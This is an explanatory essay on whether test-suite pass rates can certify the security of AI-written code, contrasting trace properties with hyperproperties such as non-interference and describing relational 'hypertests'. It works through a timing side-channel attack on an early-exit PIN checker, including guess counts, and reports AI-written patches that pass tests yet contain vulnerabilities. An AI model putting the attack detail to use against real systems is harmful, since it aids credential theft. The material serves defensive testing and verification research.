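# Can test-suite pass rates certify the security of AI-written code? Trace properties and hyperproperties

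## What a test run observes and what a security policy asks

Language models write code ranging from single functions to patches (sets of edits) for programs hundreds of thousands of lines long. People mostly check this code with tests, which run the program on a chosen input and compare what it does with what it should do. The pass rate, the share of tests or whole tasks passed, has become the usual measure of how well a model programs, and AI companies publish pass rates when they release a model.

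A security policy is a rule about what a program may do or reveal. A program can break the rule "never write to the network after reading a file" in one execution, and an observer of that execution could identify the moment it happened. The rule "public outputs reveal nothing about secrets" concerns how executions with different secrets compare, so no single execution can show whether a program follows it. Computer scientists call the first rule a trace property and the second a hyperproperty. The distinction matters for AI-written code because the tests in common use mostly judge executions one at a time.

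### How a benchmark grades code

A coding benchmark is a collection of tasks with a fixed grading procedure. For each task, the model usually receives the existing code and a description of a bug or a wanted feature, and it writes a change to the code. The graders then run a test suite that the model has not seen. Every test has an oracle, the rule for whether that run passes. In ordinary test code, the oracle is an assertion such as "the function returns 4". The test results determine whether the model passes the task, and its pass rate is the share of tasks it passes.

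For *SWE-bench*, the best-known example, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after applying the human programmer's fix, and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

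Running the tests on both versions of the code also separates them into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code, so they show whether a patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both, so if one fails on the patched code, the patch has broken something that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

To grade a model's patch, the benchmark's software restores the project to its state before the human fix, installs it, adds the tests, applies the patch, runs the test script and reads the log. Jimenez and colleagues report the percentage of tasks resolved. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes, so a model that passes 51 tests out of 52 gets no credit. A test missing from the log counts as failed, and a patch that does not apply scores zero.

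One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its username checker accepted names that ended in a line break because its search pattern ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The human fix, shown in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. A suitable test submits a name with a line break at the end and passes if the checker rejects it. Another Django task concerns a login function that should not query the database when it receives no username. The oracle can't check this from the return value alone, so the test has to count queries during the run. An oracle can check only what the test setup records, a limitation that also applies to secrets.

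Scores under this scheme have risen steeply. The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for fairness. The same model reached 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection from Deng, Da and colleagues (2025).

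OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its reviewers had audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Models' training data also included some of the human fixes, which the models could reproduce. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Many of the faults cause tests to reject good code, but tests with low coverage can pass an incomplete fix, and low coverage was the label human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

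Despite all this, researchers still use the format. In November 2026, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 50 from SWE-bench Verified to compare coding agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), from the same month, describes using SWE-bench tests to train a model on about 280 tasks, with a reward of 1 if the suite passed and 0 otherwise.

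Company announcements have begun to feature newer benchmarks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which covers a model released in November 2026, lists two coding benchmarks in its results table, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of FrontierCode, which kept hidden tests and added criteria from each project's maintainers. A language model applies some of these criteria by reading the patch. Their six headings are correct behaviour, no regressions, clean builds, the quality of tests written by the model being evaluated, restraint in scope, and code quality, with no separate heading for security. FrontierSWE v2 scores each of 34 very long tasks from 0 to 100% instead of marking it pass or fail, according to *FrontierSWE (v2)* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks. DeepSWE stays closer to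 the older pattern. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's graders as hand-written programs that check observable behaviour and leave the implementation open.

### Traces, and policies about them

A trace is a record of one execution of a program, written as a sequence of states or events. It includes whatever the analyst assumes an observer can see, so if an attacker could time the program's replies, the states need a clock. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, treat every trace as infinite, mostly for convenience, by repeating the final state forever when a program stops. They model the system as the set T of all traces the program can produce.

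A trace property is a requirement that each execution meets or breaks on its own. Formally it is a set P of traces, the allowed ones, and a system satisfies it if all of its traces are in that set:

T ⊆ P

The rule that a program must not write to the network after reading a file can be expressed as a set of traces, P. If t[i] is the state at position i of trace t, then P contains every trace that has no positions i < j with a file read at t[i] and a network write at t[j]. A program violates the rule if even one of its traces has such a pair of positions, whatever its other traces contain.

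Access control, the rule that users do only what their permissions allow, has the same form. The system keeps a table of each user's rights over each object. For every step of a trace, the table from one step earlier must contain the rights that the step needs. One unauthorised read puts the trace outside P. The Django rule about usernames also has this form, since accepting one name that ends with a line break violates it.

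A hyperproperty is a requirement on a program's whole set of executions. Formally it is a set H whose members are themselves sets of traces, one for each system that the policy allows. A system satisfies the policy if its own set of traces is one of them:

T ∈ H

The definitions differ only in whether T must be a subset of P or an element of H. One can in principle check T ⊆ P by examining each trace in T separately, but checking T ∈ H may require considering all of T together.

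Non-interference is the policy that secret inputs make no difference to what a public observer sees. (The literature says "high" for secret and "low" for public.) Clarkson and Schneider render the original definition, which covers deterministic systems, as a condition on T: for every trace t in T there must be another trace t′ in T with no secret inputs at all and with the same public events as t. In symbols, with ε for the empty sequence:

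∀ t ∈ T, ∃ t′ ∈ T: secretInputs(t′) = ε and publicEvents(t′) = publicEvents(t)

An observer who sees only the public events then cannot tell whether any secret input occurred. Whether the policy permits t depends on whether t′ exists, and t alone is not enough to determine that.

Suppose a payroll service lets anyone ask how many pages are in the confidential staff report. The answer is 3 with one set of salaries and 4 with another, and nothing else the public can see changes. Both answers are correct, so a functional test, which checks whether one run does what the feature request describes, would pass in both cases. The service still leaks information about salaries, and detecting the leak requires comparing the two runs.

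Observational determinism, a form of non-interference, makes this comparison explicit. It requires that any two runs that look the same to a public observer at the start look the same throughout. "Look the same" can be defined in different ways. The version that Clarkson and Schneider adopt from earlier work allows one run to halt where the other continues, so a program could satisfy the definition and still reveal a secret by whether it terminates.

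Hyperproperties can also concern things other than secrecy, such as mean response time. A service contract may require a mean response time of at most one second. This is a trace property if it applies to each execution separately, and a hyperproperty if it applies to the mean over all executions. Suppose there are ten executions with one request each, nine taking 0.5 seconds and one taking 4. The overall mean is 0.85 seconds, so the system satisfies the hyperproperty, although the slow execution violates the trace property. If three of the ten executions took 4 seconds, the mean would be 1.55 seconds and the system would violate both. Whether a 4-second execution is acceptable under the hyperproperty therefore depends on the other executions.

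One can restate any trace property P as a hyperproperty by listing every set of traces that lies wholly inside P. But no set of allowed traces expresses some hyperproperties, such as non-interference. In arguments about testing, people who contrast hyperproperties with trace properties mean only those that cannot be restated as trace properties, and the word has that narrower sense from here on.

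An ordinary test run produces a finite prefix of one trace from T, and the oracle decides whether that prefix is acceptable. A typical SWE-bench verdict combines about fifty such decisions, each about a separate run, and T usually contains far more traces than anyone could execute.

### Where the concepts come from

The terms safety and liveness, which describe properties of single traces, came out of work on proving programs correct. Leslie Lamport first defined both informally, borrowing the names from the theory of Petri nets (diagrams that model processes running side by side), and later gave the first formal definition of safety. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so a finite part of one trace can show any violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite part of a trace can show that it won't.

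The network rule is a safety property. "Every request eventually gets a response" is a liveness property, and no test can refute it, because the response might arrive just after the tester stops waiting. Testers use a timeout instead, which replaces the liveness property with a safety property that has a deadline. In 1985 Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider published the first formal definition of liveness and proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

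Secrecy has a separate history, in the study of computers shared by people with different security clearances. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced non-interference in 1982. Under their definition, deleting every command issued by users with high clearances must not change what users with low clearances observe. Other researchers then extended the idea to systems that can respond in more than one way to the same input. John McLean first formalised security policies as properties of sets of traces. His version of the extended policy requires that for any two traces of a system, there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other.

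Michael Clarkson and Schneider brought the two lines together in a 2008 conference paper, followed by a longer journal version in 2010. They coined the term "hyperproperty", generalised safety and liveness to hyperproperties, and proved the matching theorem, that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. Every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property. They call this suggestive but don't make a general claim, because that would need a formal definition of "information-flow policy", and researchers have not agreed on one.

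### Four views on certification

Certifying a program here means vouching that it satisfies a stated security policy. The definitions above are undisputed, but people can draw quite different conclusions from them about AI-written code. One is that no functional pass rate can certify security, because verdicts on separate runs cannot settle whether a program satisfies a policy about how runs relate. Another is that testers can run a program several times and compare the results, which would let them check k-safety policies, whose violations a fixed number of finite runs can always show. A third is that the distinction between single-run and multi-run policies matters less than the theory suggests, because most real vulnerabilities show in a single run and good security tests can catch them. A fourth is that only proof can certify security, because any test, even one that compares runs, samples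 a few of a program's executions, while the policy covers all of them.

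## The view that no functional pass rate can certify security

On this view, passing functional tests is the wrong kind of evidence that code satisfies a policy such as non-interference, and more functional tests would not help.

1. A functional test runs the program once, and its oracle accepts or rejects that run without regard to any other.
2. One can merge all the oracles in a suite into a single set P of acceptable traces. A trace belongs to P if the oracle for its input accepts it, or if the suite has no test for that input.
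3. A program that passes the whole suite has produced some traces that lie in P. If the suite covered every input and every way the program could respond, a full pass would show that T ⊆ P. That is a trace property, and a pass rate cannot show more.
4. Non-interference is not equivalent to any trace property.
5. A full pass can therefore leave open whether the program keeps its secrets.

How benchmarks combine verdicts doesn't affect this argument. SWE-bench compares verdicts from before and after the human fix only to sort its tests, and a model's pass rate averages verdicts on different programs. A test that runs a function twice and compares the results is a relational test, and the argument concerns suites that have none.

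### Why no set of traces captures the policy

Most of the weight falls on step 4. Clarkson and Schneider write observational determinism, the form of non-interference that compares runs in pairs, as a set of systems:

OD = { T : for all t, t′ ∈ T, if t[0] =L t′[0] then t ≈L t′ }

Here =L holds between two states, and ≈L between two traces, that a public observer cannot tell apart. The version of ≈L used here ignores repeated states that look the same to that observer. Running a loop a few more times without changing anything public therefore makes no difference to ≈L, so the definition covers running time only if the states include a clock.

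Suppose some set P of allowed traces captured this policy, so that T ⊆ P exactly when T is in OD. Take two traces, t₁ and t₂, that look the same to the public at the start and then give different public outputs. In the payroll service described earlier, these could be the runs that output "3 pages" and "4 pages". A system whose only trace is t₁ satisfies OD, because it has no second trace that could differ from t₁. So {t₁} ⊆ P, which means that t₁ is in P. By the same reasoning, t₂ is in P. But then {t₁, t₂} ⊆ P, so the system with both traces should satisfy OD. It doesn't, so no such P exists.

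A system with only one trace is unrealistic, since a real payroll service has to run whatever the salaries are, but the proof also works for programs that handle every input. Suppose one version of the service always answers 3 and another always answers 4. Neither reveals anything about salaries, so P must contain every trace of both. The leaky service answers 3 for some salaries and 4 for others, so each of its traces is also a trace of one of the constant versions. The leaky service therefore also satisfies P.

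A program that always gives the same public reply keeps its secrets, whatever that reply is. If a test oracle that judges one run at a time rejects any reply, it will therefore fail the secure program that always gives that reply. It can avoid failing secure programs only by passing every program.

### A PIN check that gives the right answers

The standard illustration is a function that checks a secret PIN against a guess. Saha, Eiers and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Adaptive Attack Synthesis*, analyse a Java version for four-digit PINs. It compares the digits from left to right and returns "no" at the first mismatch. The later the mismatch, the more instructions the computer executes:

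| Correct leading digits | Answer | Instructions executed | PINs that would give this result for a given guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 63 | 9,000 |
| 1 | no | 78 | 900 |
| 2 | no | 93 | 90 |
| 3 | no | 108 | 9 |
| 4 | yes | 123 | 1 |

In *String Analysis for Side Channels with Segmented Oracles*, Bang, Aydin and colleagues compare a checker of this kind with one that always checks every character before answering. In their model, the second checker takes the same time on every run. For four-digit PINs, there are 10,000 possible secrets and 10,000 possible guesses, or 10⁸ pairs, and both checkers give the same answer on every pair. Both would therefore pass 100% of the tests in a functional suite that covered every pair.

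An attacker who sees only the answers may need 10,000 guesses to find the PIN. If the attacker can also time the early-exit checker, they can work out one digit at a time and need at most 37 guesses. Each wrong guess rules out a value in one position, and nine wrong guesses in a position leave only the tenth value. The attacker can therefore make at most 36 wrong guesses across the four positions before guessing the PIN correctly.

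Software by Saha and colleagues generated an attack that found the PIN 1337 in 27 guesses. Two guesses failed on the first digit, nine on the second, eight on the third and seven on the fourth, and the last was correct. The reduction in guesses grows quickly with the length of the secret. For a nine-letter password, *NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) puts the worst case at 234 guesses instead of 26⁹, about 5.4 trillion.

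Bang and colleagues measure the leak as the average information, in bits, that an attacker gains from one observation. For a random guess at a four-digit PIN, their formula gives about 0.0015 bits if the attacker sees only the answer and 0.52 bits, roughly 350 times as much, if the attacker can also time the early-exit checker.

These figures assume that the attacker can tell the run lengths apart. Saha and colleagues use the number of instructions as a stand-in for time, assume noise-free measurements, and treat run lengths as identical if they differ by less than a chosen threshold. Network noise would slow the attack or, if severe enough, make it impractical. Still, comparisons that stop early exposed both the Xbox 360 and Google's Keyczar cryptographic library to real attacks. Researchers also still use the flaw as a test case. *DALC-CT* (2026), which presents a tool for finding timing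 leaks in compiled code, includes a C version that it describes as functionally correct but not constant-time.

### Which policy the early exit breaks

The early-exit checker and the full-compare checker both break non-interference. If the guess is 1234, the public answer is "yes" when the PIN is 1234 and "no" otherwise, so the secret affects what the public sees. Even from a failed login, the attacker learns that the guess was wrong, as Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification*, and a PIN check that revealed nothing would be useless.

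The policy that separates the two checkers has to let the program reveal the answer and nothing more. Sabelfeld and Myers define such a policy in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, with password checking as one of their examples. The programmer lists the expressions whose values the program may reveal. If two starting states agree on all public data and on the values of those expressions, the program's publicly visible behavior must be the same from both.

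For the PIN check, the one permitted expression is whether the secret equals the guess. Let obs(s, g) be everything the attacker observes when the PIN is s and the guess is g. The policy then requires, for all PINs s and s′ and every guess g:

if (s = g) and (s′ = g) have the same truth value, then obs(s, g) = obs(s′, g)

If both PINs equal the guess, they are the same PIN and the condition holds trivially. The policy therefore requires, in effect, that every rejection of a given guess look the same. Sabelfeld and Myers compare the values of public variables when the program ends, so their comparison covers timing only if running time is treated as a public variable.

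The early-exit checker breaks this policy, and the full-compare checker satisfies it. With the guess 1234, the early-exit checker executes 78 instructions if the PIN is 1999 and 63 if the PIN is 5678, although it answers "no" both times. The attacker faces only one PIN and sees only one of these runs, but if they know how the checker works, a run of 78 instructions lets them rule out every PIN that would have produced 63.

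Like non-interference, this policy is not a trace property. A rejection after 63 instructions is harmless if every rejection of that guess takes 63, and the same is true of 78. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes attacks that produce a trace the original program could never have produced from attacks whose traces are possible individually but not as a set. It gives the timing attack on a password checker as an example of the second kind. Someone could find the PIN within 27 guesses by luck, with a probability of 0.27%. Only a method that does about as well for every PIN shows that the checker is leaking.

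The policy doesn't restrict how often the attacker may guess, so the full-compare checker satisfies it and still reveals the PIN after enough attempts. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a similar problem with a rule that lets a shop reveal four digits of a credit card number per purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits obtains the whole number over several purchases. Locking the account after a few wrong guesses would help protect the PIN, and the lock-out rule is a trace property that functional tests can check.

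### Coverage and comparison

People who say that tests can't certify security often treat two limits as one, though either can apply without the other. The first is that a suite covers only some inputs, and the program may misbehave on others. The second is that a suite that judges each run alone will miss a fault that appears only when runs are compared.

| | Each run judged alone | Runs judged against one another |
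|---|---|---|
| **Sampled inputs** | Can reveal a breach of a trace property, but cannot rule one out on untried inputs. Most benchmark suites are here. | Can reveal a breach of a policy such as observational determinism, but cannot rule one out among untried runs. |
| **All inputs** | Settles a trace property. The 10⁸ functional tests of the PIN check are here, and they miss the timing leak. | Settles observational determinism, for whatever the tests record. |

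The bottom row applies to deterministic programs, in which each input produces exactly one trace. If chance or the scheduling of parallel tasks also affects the outcome, running every input once misses some traces.

Much of the published evidence that AI-written code can pass its tests and still be insecure concerns test coverage. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model Kimi-2.6 wrote programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. Three of its programs passed the full public test suite, but attacks against them succeeded in 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 conclusive attempts. The programs sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, although the description given to the model included a rule about overlaps. In another setting of the experiment, the same model wrote programs that did check for overlaps, and the attacks succeeded 0, 2 and 0 times out of 9.

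The public tests checked whether the code reassembled messages correctly, but not whether it refused messages it should discard. But "discard a message whose fragments overlap" is a trace property, and one test with overlapping fragments would have exposed the fault. The failure therefore belongs in the top left cell of the table.

A suitable security test could also catch many of the faults in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025). The paper reports 135 manually confirmed vulnerabilities that the model Llama 3.3 introduced in patches for SWE-bench issues, against 12 in the developers' own patches. It argues that functional tests alone would be unlikely to catch such vulnerabilities. The types it highlights include command injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a system command. A security test could catch this because it can happen in a single run.

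Even good security tests have limited coverage. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses such tests to guide models as they write code, but cautions that passing a finite set of them cannot establish security against arbitrary attacks. How strongly a sample of passed tests supports a security claim is a statistical question for both trace properties and hyperproperties.

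Comparing runs doesn't remove the coverage limit either. Blackwell and colleagues write that the only true measurement of a program's leaks would require running it on every possible input. This is infeasible for almost any interesting program, so their tool estimates leaks from runs on many generated inputs.

The argument from hyperproperties therefore adds only the difference between the two columns. It shows that even a complete set of functional tests can miss a leak. It gives no reason to think that comparison is what usually goes wrong in practice, and these examples of AI-written code don't show that either.

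### When judging single runs is enough

No trace property is equivalent to non-interference (step 4), but one could be stronger, so that any program satisfying it also satisfies non-interference. The newsletter Computer Things recommends looking for such a property as the easiest way to check a hyperproperty. Checking a trace property takes less computation. The newsletter roughly estimates that, for a system with a million states, a tool that checks one state at a time would have to check a trillion pairs of states for a policy about two runs.

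A trace property, given as a set P of allowed traces, guarantees observational determinism if and only if P itself, treated as a single system, satisfies that policy. If P satisfies it, no two traces in P violate the policy together, so a program whose traces all come from P satisfies it too. If P does not satisfy it, the system whose traces are exactly those in P meets the trace property but violates the policy.

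The specification has to determine everything the public can observe, without reference to secrets. For example, suppose an observer of Django's username checker sees only whether it accepts a name. The rule for valid names determines this from the name alone, so a checker that follows the rule for every possible name cannot reveal anything else on the server through its verdict. Nobody needs to compare two runs to know this.

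Exact expected values are not enough by themselves to rule out leaks. Tests of the payroll service could require exactly 3 pages for one set of salaries and exactly 4 for another, but these page counts come from the secret report, so a service that passes the tests leaks information about that report.

A stronger rule for the PIN check would require every run to return the correct answer and execute exactly the same number of instructions, say 123. A tester can judge each run against this rule separately, and a program that satisfies it on all 10⁸ pairs reveals nothing through its answer or its instruction count except whether the guess was right. The early-exit checker would fail on any guess with a wrong digit. The functional tests missed the leak because they recorded the answer but not the instruction count.

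Such rules also reject some safe programs. A PIN checker that always executes 130 instructions leaks no more than one that always executes 123. Programmers of cryptographic software commonly follow a broader rule, constant-time programming, which forbids branches, memory addresses and the operands of variable-speed instructions from depending on secrets. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (Tsoupidi, Troubitsyna and Papadimitratos, 2024) describes an alternative that keeps the secret-dependent branch but pads the shorter path until both take equally long. If the padding works, the program doesn't leak through its running time, but it still breaks the constant-time rule because it branches on a secret.

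*Security Tests as Executable Specifications* notes that a security test may reject a safe implementation that behaves differently from the expected one. Similarly, D'Osualdo, Farzan and Dreyer (2022) observe that one can derive a policy about several runs from a full description of what a program computes, but that proving the full description is generally harder than the policy requires.

A program can therefore pass every test and still leak a secret in three ways. The specification may be loose and permit several observable results, with the secret determining which one the program produces, or the specification may itself mention the secret. The leak may use a side channel that the tests don't record. Or it may occur only on untested inputs. A full pass rules out a leak if the specification is tight and doesn't mention the secret, the tests record everything the attacker can see, and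 they cover every input.

Ordinary benchmark suites leave all of these openings. Their designers have good reason to keep specifications loose, since a fair test should accept any correct solution. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench treated tests that reject correct code as faulty. Benchmark tests also seldom record measurements such as instruction counts.

Deciding what to record is hard even for specialists. The confidentiality proof for seL4, an unusually thoroughly verified operating-system kernel, covers the kernel's internal storage channels but not timing channels. Checking source code for timing leaks isn't enough, because the compiler may turn a constant-time expression back into a branch. Tsoupidi and colleagues, drawing on an earlier survey, could identify only two of eleven well-known cryptographic libraries whose developers test the compiled code for constant-time execution.

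The view is therefore right about functional pass rates as benchmarks now compute them, but it goes too far if it rules out every check on single runs. Such a check could in principle guarantee secrecy for programs with a small, fully specified public interface, although testing every input would usually be impractical.

### Patches that only remove behaviours

Loose specifications can also allow a change that makes a secure program insecure. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system chooses unpredictably between outputting 0, 1, or a secret bit h. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on h. The system satisfies it because both 0 and 1 are possible whatever h is. If someone removes some of the system's behaviours so that it always outputs h, the new system reveals the secret every time, even though each of its traces was also a possible trace of the old one.

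(The policy concerns only which outputs are possible. If the original system picked each action a third of the time, it would output h's value in two thirds of runs, and a patient observer could work out h.)

This can't happen with a trace property. If all the old traces lie in P and the new program has only some of them, then all the new traces lie in P as well. Computer scientists call this narrowing "refinement". It is a normal way to develop software, because the specification leaves choices open and the programmer settles them. A program that settles a choice based on a secret still passes every single-run test that the old program was certain to pass.

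A patch could do this by accident. Suppose a public staff directory lists two employees in whatever order the database returns them, and either order can occur regardless of their salaries. Someone complains that the order keeps changing, so a patch sorts the list by a column that happens to hold salaries. Each listing was possible before the patch, so any test that accepted both orders still passes, but the public can now tell from the order which employee earns more.

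Clarkson and Schneider prove that one class of hyperproperties, the safety hyperproperties, survives the removal of behaviours. These are the policies for which a finite number of finite runs can show any violation, so they include the k-safety policies. If a patch only removes behaviours, the old program could already produce every run that the patched program can. Any set of runs that proves a violation in the patched program therefore proves one in the old program too.

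Observational determinism is one of them, with k = 2. The unpatched staff directory already violated this policy, since two runs that looked alike at the start could list the names in different orders. A check for the policy would have flagged the directory before the patch, when the varying order was still harmless. The policy still holds after refinement because it forbids all visible unpredictability from the outset, including unpredictability unrelated to secrets. Clarkson and Schneider mention scheduling as a case where one might reasonably want to allow such unpredictability.

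Policies that do allow it tend to be fragile. John McLean's version of non-interference requires that, for any two traces, there is a third that combines them. A patch that removes the third trace therefore breaks the policy, even though it adds no new behaviour.

Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, give a test based on how a policy is written. A policy that refers only to "all" traces, as observational determinism does, still holds after refinement. If a policy also requires that some trace "exists", they can guarantee in general only that it still holds when the refined system has exactly the same behaviours as the original.

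Most patches by AI models fall outside this protection because they add behaviours. The Django username fix, for example, made the checker reject a name that it used to accept, and the old program could not produce a trace with that rejection. A deterministic program has a single trace for each input, so a patch that only removed behaviours would have to stop the program from running on some inputs. The theorem therefore mainly concerns programs whose behaviour can vary on the same input, for example in the order of results or the timing of parallel tasks.

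It also assumes that the old and new programs have the same observable features. Lamport and Schneider discuss refinements that break this assumption, such as describing a screen by its pixels instead of its characters. A policy that mentions only characters may miss information in the pixels. Similarly, a patch that adds a cache can leave every reply unchanged but make some replies faster than others. If the original analysis did not record response times, its result does not cover what an observer could learn from them.

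## The view that tests can be widened to compare runs

The argument against functional pass rates concerns suites without relational tests. People who hold the second view reply that testers can add such tests. A relational test can call a function twice, with the same public input but different secrets, and fail if the public results differ. For many secrecy policies, two runs are enough to prove a violation.

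### Policies that a few runs can break

Alpern and Schneider define a safety property as one that forbids a bad thing that an observer can detect in finite time and that no later event can undo. Clarkson and Schneider keep both conditions but allow the evidence to be several partial traces instead of one. They imagine an observer who watches the system run and can restart it at any time. At any point, this observer has collected a finite set of partial traces, which is also all a tester ever has.

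Let M be such a set, and write M ≤ T if every partial trace in M is the beginning of some trace in T. A policy H is k-safety if, for every system T that violates it, some M meets three conditions:

- M ≤ T, so the system can produce this evidence.
- M contains at most k partial traces.
- Every system T′ with M ≤ T′ also violates H.

The third condition makes M a proof. Whatever else the system can do, it has already broken the policy.

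With k = 1, this is the definition of an ordinary safety property. Observational determinism is 2-safety, and higher values of k also occur. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, all needed to reconstruct it, and outputs one share per run. The policy that the system must never output all k shares across its runs is k-safety, because an observer may need k runs to collect them.

If the policy has to hold for every possible number of shares, no single k is large enough. A finite set of runs can still prove any particular violation, but a tester doesn't know in advance how many runs that will take.

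### Turning two runs into one

Clarkson and Schneider's Theorem 2 connects these policies to ordinary testing. It uses the k-product of a system, written Tᵏ, which consists of k copies running side by side. For k = 2, take any two traces t and t′ of T. The product then has the trace

(t[0], t′[0]), (t[1], t′[1]), (t[2], t′[2]), …

The theorem states that for any system T and any k-safety policy H, there is an ordinary safety property P such that

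T ∈ H if and only if Tᵏ ⊆ P

P can be the set of combined traces whose k component traces, treated as a complete system, satisfy H. If T violates H, at most k partial runs are enough to prove it. Extending those runs to full traces and placing them side by side gives a trace of Tᵏ outside P. Conversely, if a trace of Tᵏ lies outside P, its components violate H. Adding the other traces of T cannot remove the violation, so T violates H as well. A finite part of any combined trace outside P is enough to show that it lies outside, so P is a safety property.

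This is consistent with the earlier proof that no set of traces captures observational determinism, because that proof concerned traces of T, while P is a set of traces of a different system, Tᵏ.

Programmers can apply the idea directly to code through a technique called self-composition. The function below computes the length of the confidential payroll report from the earlier example. Each page lists up to 20 employees, and a six-digit salary adds one page.

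```python
def pages(staff, top_salary):
    n = staff // 20
    if top_salary >= 100000:
        n = n + 1
    return n
```

The number of staff is public and the top salary is secret. The self-composed version contains two copies of the calculation. They share the public input, but each has its own secret and its own variables:

```python
def pages_twice(staff, top_salary_1, top_salary_2):
    n_1 = staff // 20
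    if top_salary_1 >= 100000:
        n_1 = n_1 + 1
    n_2 = staff // 20
    if top_salary_2 >= 100000:
        n_2 = n_2 + 1
    assert n_1 == n_2
```

With 60 staff, `pages` correctly returns 3 if the top salary is 90,000 and 4 if it is 120,000. But `pages_twice(60, 90000, 120000)` fails its assertion in a single run with an ordinary oracle.

The two copies here run one after the other. If the first never finishes, the program never reaches the assertion, so this version can miss leaks in programs that run indefinitely. Running the copies side by side, as in the theorem, allows a comparison at every step.

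Gilles Barthe and colleagues proposed self-composition in 2004 as a way to prove that programs don't leak secrets, and Tachio Terauchi and Alex Aiken extended it to other policies about two runs. Theorem 2 generalises their results to k runs. Testers can use the same construction, because it lets any tool that searches for a failing assertion in one program search for a leak.

### Hypertests

Kinder's *Hypertesting* defines a hypertest as a set of test cases that a tester runs and judges together. A k-hypertest contains k test cases. For a k-safety policy, a failing k-hypertest proves that the program violates the policy, while a passing one gives only some confidence that the policy holds. The same is true of ordinary tests of safety properties.

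Kinder expects the degree of confidence to be hard to quantify. Testers often judge a suite by its line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the suite executes. A single call, `pages(60, 120000)`, executes every line of the payroll function, so a suite can have full line coverage without comparing any two salaries.

Judging a hypertest can also be difficult if the policy isn't a k-safety policy. In the extreme case, the hypertest contains every possible input, and deciding whether it passes amounts to verifying the whole program. Kinder therefore recommends starting with k-safety policies, for which a tester needs to judge only k runs at a time.

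*Hypertesting of Programs* (Pasqua, Ceccato and Tonella, 2024) describes a common form for such tests. If the inputs of any k runs meet one condition, their outputs must meet another. Non-interference compares two runs (k = 2) and requires equal public outputs whenever the public inputs are equal. The policy for the PIN check adds an input condition, that the guess is right in both runs or wrong in both.

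This kind of oracle does not require a known correct answer. The assertion in `pages_twice` works even if nobody has calculated how long the report should be. For the same reason, testers already compare runs of programs whose correct output is hard to specify, such as machine-learning systems. They call this metamorphic testing, and Pasqua and colleagues treat the relations it checks as a kind of hyperproperty.

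Kinder also suggests hypertests for cryptographic mistakes. The chat program Cryptocat once treated a string of decimal digits as an array of arbitrary bytes, which greatly reduced the number of possible keys. Any one of those keys could have come from a sound generator, so only the distribution of keys over many runs reveals the fault.

### Which pairs of runs count

A suite of 1,000 runs contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. A pair can be used to check non-interference only if its two runs have the same public inputs and different secrets. Most pairs are useless for this because their public inputs differ, so their outputs may legitimately differ too. If the suite never repeats a public input, it has no usable pairs.

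Repeating inputs by luck is unlikely. If the public input is a random 32-bit number, the expected number of matching pairs among 1,000 runs is about 0.0001. A tester therefore has to plan the repetition, and the same 1,000 runs can give very different numbers of usable pairs:

| Different public inputs | Different secrets tried with each | Usable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 500 | 2 | 500 |
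| 100 | 10 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 100 | 49,500 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 499,500 |

The last row has the most pairs, but they all use the same public input. If the leak appears only on a different request, none of those pairs will reveal it.

Comparing the runs takes little computation. If a program is deterministic, all runs with the same public input should give the same public output, so the tester can compare each output with the first one instead of checking every pair. Most of the added computation comes from the extra runs, since each public input needs at least two, which doubles the minimum size of a suite.

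The number of pairs a tester needs depends on how often different secrets produce visibly different runs. For the early-exit PIN checker, two random PINs tested against the same guess produce rejections with different instruction counts about 18% of the time. Ten such pairs would therefore have about an 87% chance of exposing the leak, which all 10⁸ functional tests miss. But if a program leaks only when a 32-bit secret has one particular value, a random pair has about a one in two billion chance of including that value. Relational tests, like functional tests, are poor at finding such rare triggers by chance.

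### Tools that search for leaks

An early approach was to test the mechanisms meant to prevent leaks. In 2013, Cătălin Hriţcu and colleagues used QuickCheck, a tool that generates random test cases, to produce small programs that an information-flow monitor or type system would accept. They ran these programs and checked separately whether non-interference held, so a leak meant the mechanism was faulty. According to Kinder, the generated programs had only a few instructions each. The group also thought symbolic execution, which analyses many inputs at once, was promising, but an existing engine they tried was ineffective.

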